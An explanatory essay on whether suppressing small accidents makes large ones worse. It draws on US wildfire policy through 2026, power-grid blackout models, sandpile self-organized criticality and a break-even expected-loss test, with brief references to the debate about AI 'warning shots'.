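# Suppressing Small Accidents and the Loss of Warning Signals in Risky Systems

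## The argument that preventing small accidents can backfire

Much safety work consists of preventing small accidents or ending them quickly. Fire crews put out brush fires while they are still a few metres across, grid engineers add spare capacity so that one failed line does not black out a town, and central banks lend to a struggling bank before its depositors panic. Such work usually reduces harm, but researchers in several fields have argued that in some systems it also makes large accidents more likely or more severe.

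In this debate, a small accident is a failure that a system survives and that its operators can learn from. A large accident causes far greater losses than all the small ones combined. Suppression means preventing small accidents or ending them quickly, regardless of how this affects the causes of large ones. Suppression sometimes removes those causes too, but the debate is not about those cases.

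The argument appears in very different fields. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) modelled failures that spread within and between linked networks. In their model, isolating a network from its neighbours was the most effective way to suppress its smallest cascades, but it made its largest ones worse. They compared this to putting out small forest fires and to designing power grids to prevent small blackouts.

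Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, set out the argument premise by premise. Their subject is AI, but their example is an onlooker who is certain that a rock climber will fall. Four feet up, the climber asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent an eventual fall. A fall now would break a few bones and a later one might kill her, so the onlooker should withhold the chalk. The argument needs three factual premises: a failure will happen sooner or later; it will be worse the more some quantity (here, height) has increased by then; and the safety measure lets that quantity increase further before the first failure. Together with the moral premise that one should not do what one expects to make things worse, these imply that one should not provide the safety measure.

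The argument is valid, so any objection must be to its premises. If the climber has a decent chance of reaching the top, chalk may save her life. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilized surgical instruments, aircraft maintenance checklists and locked front doors, since none of these obviously lets the danger grow. They also concede that a measure can soften a fall as well as delay it. Handles fixed to the rock make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so she may fall from higher up and still be hurt less.

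In a forest or a bank, the absence of small accidents can let danger grow through three quite different mechanisms, which the climber example does not illustrate. A system may have one of them without the others.

### Three mechanisms

Stored hazard is danger that a small accident would have released and that builds up when the accident is prevented. The standard example is the fuel that accumulates in a forest when small fires are put out. Similarly, roof guards that stop small slides of snow can leave the whole winter's load to come down at once. Hazard builds up this way only when small accidents would have reduced some accumulating quantity, such as fuel or snow. Many accidents don't, and a stumble on the stairs does not make the next person less likely to trip. People can also remove stored hazard without an accident, for example by shoveling the roof.

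Compensating behaviour comes in two forms. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected, as when a cyclist puts on a helmet and then rides down a hill faster. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a driver leaves a fully insured hire car on a dark street. Making the driver liable for the car would remove the moral hazard, but a similar remedy would not work for the cyclist, who already bears the whole loss from a crash.

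According to *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (2020), new strategies for reducing risk emboldened investment firms to borrow unusually large amounts, and one portfolio of about $100 billion, built on $5 billion of assets, collapsed after relatively small movements in Russian markets. The economist Hyman Minsky similarly observed that calm encourages borrowing, and this idea is the basis of a theory of financial crises. But people who take more risks because they are protected don't necessarily lose the whole benefit of the protection. A better-protected cyclist may ride a little faster and still be safer than before, so we have to measure how much of the benefit is lost.

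The last mechanism is the loss of warning signals and corrective pressure. A warning signal is an event that reveals a danger to those who could reduce it. Visible failures also create corrective pressure, the motive to repair a system, through fear, cost, liability or politics. If a fuse keeps blowing and a householder replaces it with a higher-rated one, he no longer gets the warning that the wiring is overloaded, or the nuisance that would have made him call an electrician.

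Warning events often provide both information and pressure to act, but they can provide one without the other. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. Americans already knew of Soviet scientific advances but had remained complacent about them. By 1959, the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled from its level before the launch. If the essay is right that Sputnik caused the increase, the shock provided motivation more than knowledge. Engineers, by contrast, often want to fix a machine but don't know in detail how it fails, which a wreck can show them.

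The same argument appears in the debate on AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that people who hope for a ban on more powerful AI systems should try to use accidents, when they happen, to win one. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, infer that preventing accidents may leave the public complacent and make a ban less likely. But they also argue that preventing minor accidents teaches people how to prevent catastrophic ones. This applies well beyond AI, since someone who traces a blown fuse to its cause learns more than someone who merely lets it blow. Suppressing small accidents can therefore produce information as well as destroy it, depending on whether anyone looks for the cause.

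### The selection effect

Preventing small accidents raises the average severity of the accidents that still occur, even if it has no effect on severe ones. Systems that heavily suppress small accidents therefore tend to show high average severity, but this is not proof that suppression has backfired.

A season might have 100 fires, with 90 mild ones causing 1 unit of harm each and 10 severe ones causing 5 units each. Total harm is 90 + 50 = 140, an average of 1.4 per fire. If crews put out 90% of the mild fires before they do any damage, nine mild fires and ten severe ones remain. Total harm is then 9 + 50 = 59, and the average rises to 59/19, or about 3.1. Severe fires go from a tenth of all fires to more than half, and from 36% of the harm to 85%. But the number of severe fires hasn't changed, and total harm has fallen by 81.

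The selection effect is the rise in the average severity of the remaining accidents when mild ones are removed, even if no severe ones are added. It is arithmetic and causes nothing by itself. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "suppression bias", which appears at once, and separates it from the "suppression paradox", the build-up of fuel over years. The paper's simulation isolates the bias because fires in earlier years do not affect later ones. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 4% of the burned area with no suppression and 91% under maximum suppression, though total burned area was lower with suppression.

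Whether suppression raises or lowers average severity depends on which accidents it stops. When the simulated crews let gentle fires spread and concentrated on fiercer ones, average severity was usually slightly lower than with no suppression. Kreider and colleagues also argue that people who only experience extreme fires become less willing to let mild ones burn. This would be a real causal effect of the mix of fires, even though it starts from a statistical artefact.

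Judging a policy by the size of the first accident is much the same mistake as judging it by the average size. Cappelen and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and an onlooker can save only the village. Saving it raises the toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000, but it is plainly the right thing to do because the total toll falls from 432,000 to 430,000. They reply that real cases are rarely so fixed. If the destruction of the village might have led the town to protect itself, saving the village could raise the total toll.

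### The break-even test

Whether preventing small accidents backfires depends on the expected loss, which is the damage from each kind of accident multiplied by how often it happens, added together. Suppose a system has one small accident a year, which does 1 unit of damage, and a 2% chance each year of a large accident that does 500 units. The expected loss is 1 + (0.02 × 500) = 11 units a year, and 10 of those 11 come from the large accident, even though it doesn't happen in most years.

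Suppression that removes 90% of the small accidents saves 0.9 a year. An increase of 0.18 percentage points in the chance of the large accident costs 0.0018 × 500, which is also 0.9. Suppression therefore loses on balance once the yearly chance of the large accident exceeds 2.18%. In general, it loses when

(q₁ − q₀) × L > r × c

where q₀ and q₁ are the yearly chances of the large accident before and after suppression, L is its cost, c is the yearly cost of small accidents and r is the share of them that suppression removes. If suppression itself costs money, that comes off the right-hand side. With crews that cost 0.5 a year, the threshold in the example drops to 2.08%.

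The margin is thin, since going from 2% to 2.18% means one large accident about every 46 years instead of every 50. The effect is the same if the chance stays at 2% and the cost of a large accident rises from 500 to 545. Such a small margin makes the argument hard to dismiss or prove. A century of records would contain on average 2 large accidents at the old rate and 2.18 at the new one, a difference too small to detect in any realistic accident record. Claims that suppression has or has not backfired by this margin must therefore rely mostly on evidence about the mechanisms.

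The margin is thin because the large accident does 500 times as much damage as a small one. If it did only 50 times as much, its yearly chance would have to rise from 2% to 3.8%, nearly double, before preventing small accidents did more harm than good.

The example so far assumes that suppression prevents no large accidents, which is often false. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) models an industrial accident as a succession of safety barriers, with damage that grows as more of them break. In such a system, some large accidents are small ones that nobody stopped. If suppression prevents a fifth of the large accidents this way, their yearly chance falls from 2% to 1.6%, which saves another 2 a year on top of the 0.9. Stored hazard, compensating behaviour and lost warnings would then have to add 0.58 percentage points to that chance before suppression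 became a net loss, more than three times as much as before. If suppression prevents half of the large accidents, these effects would have to add 1.18 points to a remaining chance of 1%, more than doubling it.

A simulation of Mediterranean wildfires suggests how strong this preventive effect can be. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%. It also reduced the share of that area burned by large fires, which the selection effect alone would have increased. This is only one model of one kind of landscape, but it is enough to rule out a general law that suppressing small fires must concentrate the damage in large ones.

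### Power laws and the weight of rare events

A ratio of 500 to 1 is realistic in many systems because accident sizes roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which frequency falls so slowly with size that very large events account for much of the total loss. Each tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same factor, whatever the starting size. If the factor is ten, then for every 100 accidents that each cause a loss of about 1, there are 10 that cause a loss of about 10 and one that causes a loss of about 100, so each group adds 100 to the total. If the factor is only three, there are about 33 accidents in the middle group and 11 in the top one. The three groups then add 100, 330 and 1,100, and the rarest accidents account for most of the loss.

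Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, found that the frequency of blackouts in several countries falls with size roughly as a power law. They attribute this to cascading, in which each failure weakens the grid and makes the next more likely. A standard analysis that treats failures as independent predicts that frequency falls much faster, which would make the risk from large blackouts negligible. Under a power law, large blackouts can carry as much risk as small ones, or more. They conclude that planners should try to limit blackouts of all sizes together, since measures against small ones may inadvertently make large ones more frequent.

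Power laws also make short records unreliable. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) report that average blackout size varies greatly from year to year. A decade without a large event may reflect good management or just chance.

However, a power law indicates how much is at stake but explains very little about why. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, an analysis of 19 years of North American blackouts, questions whether they fit the sandpile model, the textbook picture of stored hazard in which load builds up grain by grain until it slides. The power law also doesn't determine what suppression will do. *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* uses a simulated grid to show that mitigation may make blackouts of every size less frequent without changing the ratio of large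 to small. That would be a clear benefit, but in other cases efforts to prevent small blackouts backfire.

### Four questions to ask of any case

Preventing small accidents can let hazard build up if those accidents would have reduced some dangerous quantity, such as fuel or debt. The buildup also depends on what else reduces that quantity. If small accidents don't reduce anything, the claim that suppression stores hazard is only a metaphor.

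The argument requires people to notice the protection and actually take more risk in response, and the increase has to be large enough to matter.

Whether preventing a small accident deprives anyone of information or pressure to act depends on who would have learned from the accident, whether they would have acted, and whether an inspection or a near miss could have taught them the same thing. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another forum essay, argues that people experience a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it would mean.

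Even if suppressing small accidents builds up hazard, changes people's behaviour or hides warnings, that does not settle whether it raises total expected loss across accidents of every size. A forest can accumulate fuel and still burn less over a century, and drivers can speed up a little and still die less often. If suppression does not build up hazard, change behaviour or hide warnings that someone would have acted on, average severity rises only because there are fewer small accidents in the average. This selection effect is not a reason to stop preventing them.

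## Wildfire suppression in the western United States

Federal agencies in the western United States have spent more than a century putting out nearly every fire they could, and some of their scientists believe the fuel this left behind has made the worst fires worse. The evidence is good in dry pine forests but poor in the shrublands of southern California. Selection also explains some of the apparent effect.

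### The 10 a.m. rule and the retreat from it

In 1910, fires along the border of Montana and Idaho burned more than 3 million acres (about 1.2 million hectares) in 36 hours and killed at least 85 people. The US Forest Service, which manages the national forests, then set out to show that it could prevent another such disaster, as The Nevada Independent's *Full fire suppression by 10 a.m. Outdated rule returns* recounts. Its foresters took their view of fire from German timber plantations, where fire only destroyed wood. *The wildland fire system and challenges for engineering* (Finney, 2021) describes their campaign against light, deliberate burning, which Native peoples had used for millennia and some settlers had continued. The foresters had ended the practice on the west coast by the 1920s.

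In 1935 the Forest Service adopted the "10 a.m." rule, which required crews to control every new fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. By the 1970s the rule had become too expensive to sustain, according to Colorado Politics' *Firefighters' deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy* (2026), and forest floors were thick with dead wood. The Forest Service began letting some fires burn in 1971, after the national parks had started doing so, and a 1978 federal policy recognised fire as essential to healthy ecosystems.

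Practice changed much less than policy. Crews still stop more than 97% of fires before they reach 300 acres (about 120 hectares), and the few that escape account for over 90% of the burned area. Finney reports that these proportions have stayed roughly the same for a century.

One reason is that a manager who lets a fire burn is blamed if it escapes, while nobody can point to the later disaster the burn prevented. The return to full suppression in 2026 had a precedent. In 2011 the Forest Service let a fire in northern Minnesota burn for several weeks before it suddenly flared up, and controlling it took nearly 1,000 firefighters and $23 million. The next summer, with drought in the West and crews already stretched, the agency suspended its policy of letting remote fires burn, as Claims Journal's *Forest Service Gets More Aggressive on Small Fires* (2012) reported.

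### How fuel builds up in dry forests

The fuel argument is strongest for dry forests at low and middle elevations, such as the ponderosa pine forests of the Southwest. Frequent fires used to burn along the ground there through needles, grass and seedlings, and they rarely had enough fuel to harm mature trees. These fires also killed most of the young trees, which kept the forest open and the next fire light. A government survey of forest reserves in California's Sierra Nevada in 1900 described surface fires that burned every year without injuring the trees' roots.

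When crews put these fires out, fallen needles and branches stay on the ground. Seedlings that a light fire would have killed grow into thickets under the older trees. Foresters call these thickets ladder fuels because flames can climb them into the crowns. As the gaps between the trees fill in, a fire in the crowns can spread from tree to tree and kill large trees that had survived many surface fires.

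At first, fires in the open forest were easy to put out, so California's foresters concluded that they could exclude fire altogether and grow more timber. Skeptics warned at the time that accumulating litter would lead to uncontrollable crown fires. By 1924, even Show and Kotok, two foresters who opposed light burning, had recorded that young trees were filling the open forest and that flammable material had increased greatly. Calkin, Thompson and Finney (2015) compare these early accounts with the Rim Fire of 2013, which burned 257,314 acres of the same mountain range, much of it as crown fire, in *Negative consequences of positive feedbacks in US wildfire management*.

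The build-up also sustains itself through budgets. More fuel makes fires harder to stop, so agencies spend more on stopping them, which leaves less money for reducing the fuel. Firefighting and related costs rose from 17% of the Forest Service's appropriations in 1995 to 51% in 2014. Meanwhile, Calkin and colleagues report, the agency's budget for managing vegetation and watersheds fell by 22%.

Suppression may also encourage people to build in fire-prone places. Finney argues that heavy spending on suppression creates an illusion of control, which leads to vulnerable housing in wildlands. This is risk compensation. There is also moral hazard, because taxpayers bear much of the cost of defending houses that owners chose to build in these areas. Insured wildfire losses in the United States totaled $7.9 billion between 2002 and 2011, $6.2 billion more than in the previous decade, but that increase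 does not show how much of the building would have happened without suppression.

Logging and grazing, as well as suppression, have made forests denser. Loggers left debris and let thickets grow back. Livestock ate the grass that had carried light fires, so more saplings survived. A warmer and drier climate also makes fuel burn more readily. Still, the argument that suppression worsens fires by letting fuel build up is accepted for some forests even by its critics. Keeley and Zedler (2009), in *Large, high-intensity fire events in southern California shrublands*, dispute it for shrublands but say it applies best to the ponderosa pine forests of the Southwest and the longleaf pine forests of the Southeast.

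Logging alone does little to reduce this hazard because it takes the trunks and leaves most of the fuel, such as litter, fallen wood and small trees. Deliberate burning removes this fuel but has its own risks.

### The suppression bias

The effects of fuel, climate and firefighting are hard to separate in a forest's history, and there are almost no landscapes without fire suppression to use as a comparison. Kreider and colleagues therefore compared simulated fires that were identical except for how crews fought them.

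For each of 1,000 ignitions, their model drew a random day in a 150-day fire season and a sequence of wind speeds and moisture levels. It then simulated the fire five times, once without suppression and once under each of four suppression policies. The team repeated this at 25 levels of dryness, which represented 240 years of climate change, and separately at 25 levels of fuel. With 40 repetitions, this came to 5 million simulated fires for dryness and another 5 million for fuel.

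Under three of the policies, crews made an initial attack on every fire, arriving after four hours under moderate suppression, two hours under high and one hour under maximum. The hotter and larger a fire was when they arrived, the more likely it was to escape. Crews then slowed the fires that escaped, but they had less effect as intensity rose, and almost none on the most intense fires. Kreider and colleagues call this "regressive suppression", after a regressive tax, whose rate falls as income rises.

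Maximum suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity. On a scale of ecological damage from 0 (unburned) to 3, average severity rose by 0.21. Without suppression, the same increase would have taken about 102 years of drying from climate change under a high-emissions scenario. When fuel varied instead of dryness, suppression raised average severity by 0.22, as much as about 102 years of fuel accumulation would have.

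Suppression also made burned area grow faster as the climate dried. Burned area grew 5.0% a year under maximum suppression, doubling about every 14 years, and 1.8% a year with no suppression, doubling about every 39. As fuel increased, it grew 3.7% a year under maximum suppression and 0.7% with none.

Burned area grew faster with suppression, but it started from a much lower base and the total stayed smaller. Suppose that 100 hectares would burn in a mild decade without suppression, and that crews save 90 of them. In a dry decade 200 would burn, but the fires are fiercer and crews save only 100. The burned area then doubles without suppression, from 100 hectares to 200, and grows tenfold with it, from 10 to 100. Even so, suppression halves the area burned in the dry decade. In the model, crews can only slow or stop a fire, so fighting a fire cannot increase the area it burns.

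The model also leaves out the build-up of fuel from one fire to the next, so much of the result is a selection effect. The 102-year figure compares averages and does not mean that suppression does as much damage as a century of climate change.

Kreider and colleagues reply that leaving out the fuel build-up makes their estimate conservative. This is reasonable for average severity, since extra fuel would make the remaining fires even hotter. But it doesn't establish whether the build-up would be large enough to cancel the reduction in burned area, which we need to know for the break-even test.

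Preventing mild fires is a loss to a forest that would have benefited from them, even when the number of severe fires stays the same. The Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026), a summary for land managers, explains that after a severe fire, few living trees remain nearby to supply seed, and seedlings face harsher conditions.

Under the fourth policy, "progressive suppression", crews made no initial attack and focused on the more intense fires that they could still slow. On average, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was 17% lower than with no suppression across the range of dryness, and 15% lower across the range of fuel. As the climate dried, burned area doubled every 44 years, which was slower than even with no suppression.

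Progressive suppression would be difficult to carry out. A mild fire can turn dangerous when the wind rises, as the one in Minnesota did, and managers have to decide whether to fight it before that happens. Crews still cannot stop the most intense fires. As the climate dries and people build more houses near forests, fewer fires are both safe to leave burning and easy to contain. The policy would also produce light smoke more often. Kreider and colleagues suggest that managers could use it in remote areas and keep fighting every fire near houses. They find that even a shift from maximum to moderate suppression would greatly reduce the bias.

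### Large fires in the chaparral

Chaparral is the dense evergreen shrubland that covers many of southern California's hills. Since 1983 Richard Minnich has compared it with similar vegetation across the border in Baja California, where people have done little to suppress fires. The Mexican landscape is a patchwork of small burns of different ages, while fires in southern California burn much larger areas. Minnich concluded that suppression caused the difference.

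In his account, frequent fires used to burn patches of roughly 100 to 1,000 hectares. A burned patch then had too little fuel to carry another fire for several decades, so it acted as a barrier. Suppression let the patches grow old together and merge, until a single fire could cross them all. *A probabilistic view of chaparral and forest fire regimes in southern California* (Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno, 2009) adds that unsuppressed fires spread for months in mostly normal weather, whereas when crews put out most fires, extensive burning happens only in the rare periods of extreme weather when suppression fails. This is close to what Kreider and colleagues later called the suppression bias, combined here with a build-up of fuel.

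Keeley and Zedler tested the theory against older records. If suppression caused the large fires, there should have been none before it began. They collected 108 newspaper reports from the 19th century, when rural residents defended their houses and crops but let fires burn in the mountains. A fire near Tujunga Canyon in 1878 burned more than 7,000 hectares in its first four hours and about 24,100 in all. Another started in Santiago Canyon in 1889 and spread in hot, dry winds from inland. They considered it the largest in California's history up to the time they wrote.

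Minnich and a colleague had questioned the 1878 fire because they found no trace of it in scars on old trees and thought the map of its edge suspiciously smooth. Keeley and Zedler answered that the scarred trees stood outside the burned area, and that surveyors on foot and horseback could not have drawn a more detailed edge. Even if Keeley and Zedler were wrong about that fire, the 1889 fire would still be evidence against the claim that only suppression makes such fires possible.

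Suppression might have made large fires more common, even though a few very large ones occurred early on. On this question, Keeley and Zedler rely mainly on a count of fires above 10,000 hectares, which shows no significant change in their incidence over 130 years. Large fires are rare, so this count could miss a modest increase. Four of the eight fires of 50,000 hectares or more also occurred in the last five years of the record, which could look like a delayed result of suppression.

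But those eight fires burned through patches of many ages, including young ones that should have stopped them. Recently burned chaparral fills with short-lived plants, which die and leave a layer of fine, dry material. Keeley and Zedler put measurements of this material into a standard model of fire behaviour and found that it could carry a fire even in light wind. If young patches don't stop fires, keeping more of the landscape young will not prevent large fires. Keeley and Zedler suggest that extreme drought caused the recent cluster.

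Baja California is also an imperfect comparison because the Santa Anas, the hot, dry winds that drive southern California's largest fires, seem to weaken farther south. Differences in fire size across the border may therefore be partly due to wind.

If Keeley and Zedler are right, letting more small fires burn in the chaparral would do little to prevent large ones, and people would be safer if they built fewer houses in the path of the fires and protected the existing ones better. The main remaining uncertainty is whether suppression has made large fires slightly more frequent, since the 130-year record rules out only a dramatic increase.

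### Full suppression in 2026

In January 2026 the Interior Department, which oversees most other federal land, began merging the fire crews of four agencies into a new US Wildland Fire Service. On 8 April Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told senior officials to begin the season with "the presumption of a full suppression strategy applied to every wildfire" on the department's land. Richards (2026) reports in *Burgum's wildfire mandate* that Burgum cited a duty to protect communities, landscapes, habitat and infrastructure. OPB's *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI* (2026) reports that crews would also need explicit approval for planned burns after a certain point in the season.

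The Agriculture Department, which includes the Forest Service, issued its own memorandum on 29 April. In USDA's *Secretary of Agriculture Issues 2026 Wildfire Readiness Memorandum* (2026), Secretary Brooke Rollins said the Forest Service would continue to put out new fires quickly to protect forests and rural communities. She also told it to work on removing barriers to planned burning, so the two departments differed somewhat in their approach to fuel. In July, Forest Service chief Tom Schultz told Congress that keeping fires small protects firefighters and communities and saves money.

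In The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026), Schultz denied bringing back the 10 a.m. rule. He said that his agency had set no such deadline and that crews could contain a fire from a distance instead of attacking it directly. The historian Stephen Pyne had similarly said in KQED's *California faces rough fire season* that the old rule allowed no exceptions, while an earlier letter from Schultz was "full of wiggle room".

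Several fire scientists still objected. David Calkin, by then a former Forest Service researcher, said that the more fire people remove, the more fuel accumulates and the harder the next fires are to remove. Mark Kreider, lead author of the simulation study, told Wyoming Public Media (2025) that the policy reduced short-term risk without enough thought for the long term. The strength of these objections depends partly on how long the policy lasts. One summer of stricter suppression adds little to the fuel accumulated over a century, but several decades of it would add a great deal.

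The new fire service could also give land managers less reason to reduce fuel. An agency that pays to fight fires on its own land has a financial reason to do that work. If another agency pays, the land manager can put the work off and avoid some of the consequences, according to an article in Resources.

By the end of October, the National Interagency Fire Center's *Statistics* listed 66,721 wildfires and 9.06 million burned acres for the year. Oregon had 1,813 fires between May and October, fewer than the recent average of about 2,100, but the state broke its record of 1.9 million burned acres, with counts ranging from 2.1 to 2.5 million. Five fires accounted for more than half of the area, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Fewer fires, record damage* (2026).

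Oregon's record-low snowpack and two summer lightning storms explain much of the season without any change of policy, although fewer fires and more burned land would also be expected if suppression had backfired. The new orders to fight every fire were only a few months old, far too recent to have added much fuel. They also could change little, because the four Interior agencies were already extinguishing 98% of their fires, according to Outdoor News' *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly, reviving discredited policy* (2026). Such orders affect fires that managers would have chosen to leave, but they do not stop the ones that crews already try and fail to stop.

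The concentration of damage in a few fires is also weak evidence about policy, because the selection effect alone would produce it. The Oregon Department of Forestry kept 93% of about 1,023 fires on the land it protects to 10 acres or less. Even if each of those had reached 10 acres, together they would have burned only about 9,500 of the 226,557 acres burned in total. The other 70 or so fires accounted for at least 95% of the area burned.

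Supporters of suppression could point to Wyoming, where 63,200 acres had burned by late August, about a tenth of the 636,000 that burned in 2024. In Yellowstone Public Radio's *'Fire season is not even close to being over' says state forester* (2026), the state forester credited aggressive early attack for the difference. However, she was comparing an unfinished season with a complete one, and fire seasons vary a great deal with the weather.

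A more immediate worry was the supply of crews. From 18 July the country was at its highest level of firefighting demand. The fire chief near Reno, Nevada, where one fire destroyed 47 homes, said he had waited up to 72 hours for help. Critics argued that sending crews to every remote fire leaves fewer for the dangerous ones. If so, suppression could make large fires worse within a single summer, even without extra fuel. The Forest Service answered that attacking fires early prevents the long fires that tie up the most crews. Both effects are plausible, and the season's totals don't show which was larger.

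Suppression also puts firefighters at risk. KJZZ's *2026 wildfire season cost 20 lives and hundreds of homes* (2026) reports that 20 people had died fighting fires by late October, above the ten-year average of 15.5. Four were helicopter crew members whom flames overran in June while they attacked small fires in a remote area near the Colorado-Utah border. Vicki Christiansen, a former chief of the Forest Service, suggested that the order to put fires out aggressively may have contributed to the season's dangers. The agency replied that early attack keeps fires from growing into long, complex ones that endanger crews more, and that it never compromises safety standards. Investigators had not yet reported on the June deaths. Firefighter deaths count against suppression in the break-even test, most clearly where the fire threatened little else.

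### Which ecosystems the argument fits

The argument that suppression lets fuel build up depends on how often the land used to burn. A forest that burned every ten years would miss about ten fires in a century of complete suppression. One that burned every 200 years might miss none, and its large crown fires may be entirely natural. Suppression can still change how old and young stands are arranged in such a forest, but it has had less time to change how a fire burns.

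The small fires must also have been mild enough to remove fuel without killing the mature trees. Dry ponderosa forests meet both conditions. Chaparral historically burned every 50 to 100 years, and its fires consume the whole shrub, so there is no mild surface fire to restore. Some dry shrublands and grasslands burn too often because invasive annual grasses carry fire across them, and letting more fires burn there would make the problem worse.

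Even in ponderosa forests, the right decision depends on the particular fire. A mild fire far from any town may do almost no damage, or may do good by clearing fuel. Putting it out then prevents little or no damage, so suppression is a net loss if it even slightly raises the chance of a later crown fire. A fire that starts upwind of houses on a hot, windy day may itself become the large accident, and the damage prevented by putting it out quickly can far outweigh the benefit of letting it clear fuel. The Forest Service still had the authority to treat these fires differently in 2026, but Schultz said in August that it would not let fires burn for other objectives at that time of year.

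## Power grids, blackouts and models of cascading failure

Rising demand can push many of a power grid's lines towards their limits while nothing goes wrong. Some physicists and engineers think that preventing small blackouts lets this strain build for longer and makes the eventual blackout larger. Nobody can run the same national grid twice, once with small blackouts and once without, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. Many of these developed from a simple model of falling sand.

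### The sandpile

The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the sandpile model in 1987. In the model, grains fall one at a time on random squares of a board. A square that collects four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that go over the edge leave the board. The next grain falls only after the toppling stops.

Suppose that a grain lands on the middle square of this small board, where each number is a count of grains:

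| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 1 2 0 | 1 3 1 |
| 0 3 3 | 1 1 0 |
| 2 1 1 | 2 2 2 |

The middle square now has four grains, so it topples and gives one to each neighbour. The square on its right then has four, so it topples too, sending one grain back to the middle, one up, one down and one over the edge. Two squares have toppled, and the board holds 13 grains, as it did before the last grain fell. If all nine squares had held three grains, that grain would have toppled every one of them.

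When there is little sand on the board, most grains stay where they land and sand accumulates. Once the board is crowded, a single grain can start a long avalanche that carries a lot of sand over the edge. The amount of sand therefore settles at a level where sand falls off as fast as it is added, and avalanches of every size occur at that level. Physicists call this a critical state. Self-organized criticality is the tendency of a system to reach such a state without anyone adjusting it.

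On many kinds of network, the frequency of avalanches at this point falls with their size as a power law with exponent −3/2. The decline is slow enough that the largest, rarest avalanches account for most of the toppling.

In the laboratory experiments with real sand that Turcotte reviewed, avalanche sizes followed a power law in some cases but not in others.

Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998), in *Forest fires*, used a similar model for fires. Trees appear on random squares, and a match occasionally falls. If it hits a tree, that tree and every tree connected to it burn. Frequent matches keep the clusters of trees small, but when matches are rare, the clusters merge and one match can burn nearly everything. They called this the "Yellowstone effect", after the national park where huge fires in 1988 followed decades of suppression.

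However, the model leaves out weather. *The Fires and Fire Policy* (1989) reports that the park's managers thought climate, rather than the supply of ignitions, drove fire there. Crews also could not reliably suppress fires in most of the park's forest until aircraft became available, only three or four decades before 1988. Malamud and colleagues have better evidence for a narrower claim, that the sizes of real forest fires follow a power law over many orders of magnitude. They suggest using small and medium fires to estimate the risk of large ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes.

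### Growing demand and upgrades after blackouts

Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues built a model of a power grid in which danger also grows slowly and then drops after failures. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power* (2020) lists the model's rules. Each simulated day, demand varies at random and every line has a small chance of failing. The model reroutes the power through the remaining lines. If rerouting makes other lines fail, the model reroutes the power again until no more fail. A day counts as having a blackout if more than one part in 100,000 of the demand goes unmet.

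Over the years, demand grows everywhere by the same factor. The day after a blackout, engineers repair the lines that failed or were overloaded and multiply their capacity by a fixed factor. They also add generators when the spare generating margin falls to 20%.

A line might carry 80 units of power and have a capacity of 100. If demand grows by 2% a year, the line reaches its limit in about 11 years. If a blackout then leads engineers to raise its capacity by 10%, the line reaches its new limit in just under five years. Across the whole grid, growing demand keeps using up the capacity that upgrades add.

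The grid can therefore stay close to a dangerous level of loading for a long time. *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) reports that in several models the risk of cascading failure rises sharply at a critical loading, where the sizes of the largest blackouts also follow a power law.

The analogy with sand is loose, because an avalanche removes sand from the board, while a blackout reduces the load on a grid only until power is restored and demand returns. In the grid model, danger falls only because engineers upgrade the lines after a blackout. Small blackouts help by prompting these upgrades, so a utility that upgraded the same lines without waiting for a blackout would get the same benefit.

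This suggests which safety measures could backfire. If operators become good at rescuing the grid whenever only two or three lines are overloaded, small blackouts become rare, so engineers upgrade fewer lines while demand keeps growing. Eventually many lines are near their limits at the same time, and a single failure overloads more of them than the operators can handle. Because the danger comes from the missing upgrades, requiring engineers to upgrade every line the operators had to rescue would remove much of the danger. This would help explain why only some of the measures simulated in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* backfired.

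### Triggering small cascades on purpose

The size of the trade-off is easiest to work out in a sandpile model. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, simulated a sandpile on a network of a million nodes, each with three neighbours. A node topples when it receives its third grain and sends one grain to each neighbour. Each grain has a 5% chance of disappearing on the way. A hypothetical controller can change only how often a new grain lands on a node that already holds two and so starts a cascade.

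When 99% of new grains started a cascade, large cascades were rarer and small ones more common than with no control. When only 5% did, cascades were infrequent but some were enormous. Noël and colleagues compare triggering cascades often to setting off avalanches on a snowy slope, and suppressing them to putting out every forest fire or preventing every blackout.

This happens because, over time, grains must disappear as fast as they enter, at one per step. Each toppling sends out three grains, and each has a 5% chance of disappearing, so a toppling removes 0.15 grains on average. There must therefore be 1/0.15, or about 6.7, topplings for every grain that enters, whatever the controller does. The average cascade has about 6.7 topplings if nearly every grain starts a cascade, but about 133 if only one in 20 does.

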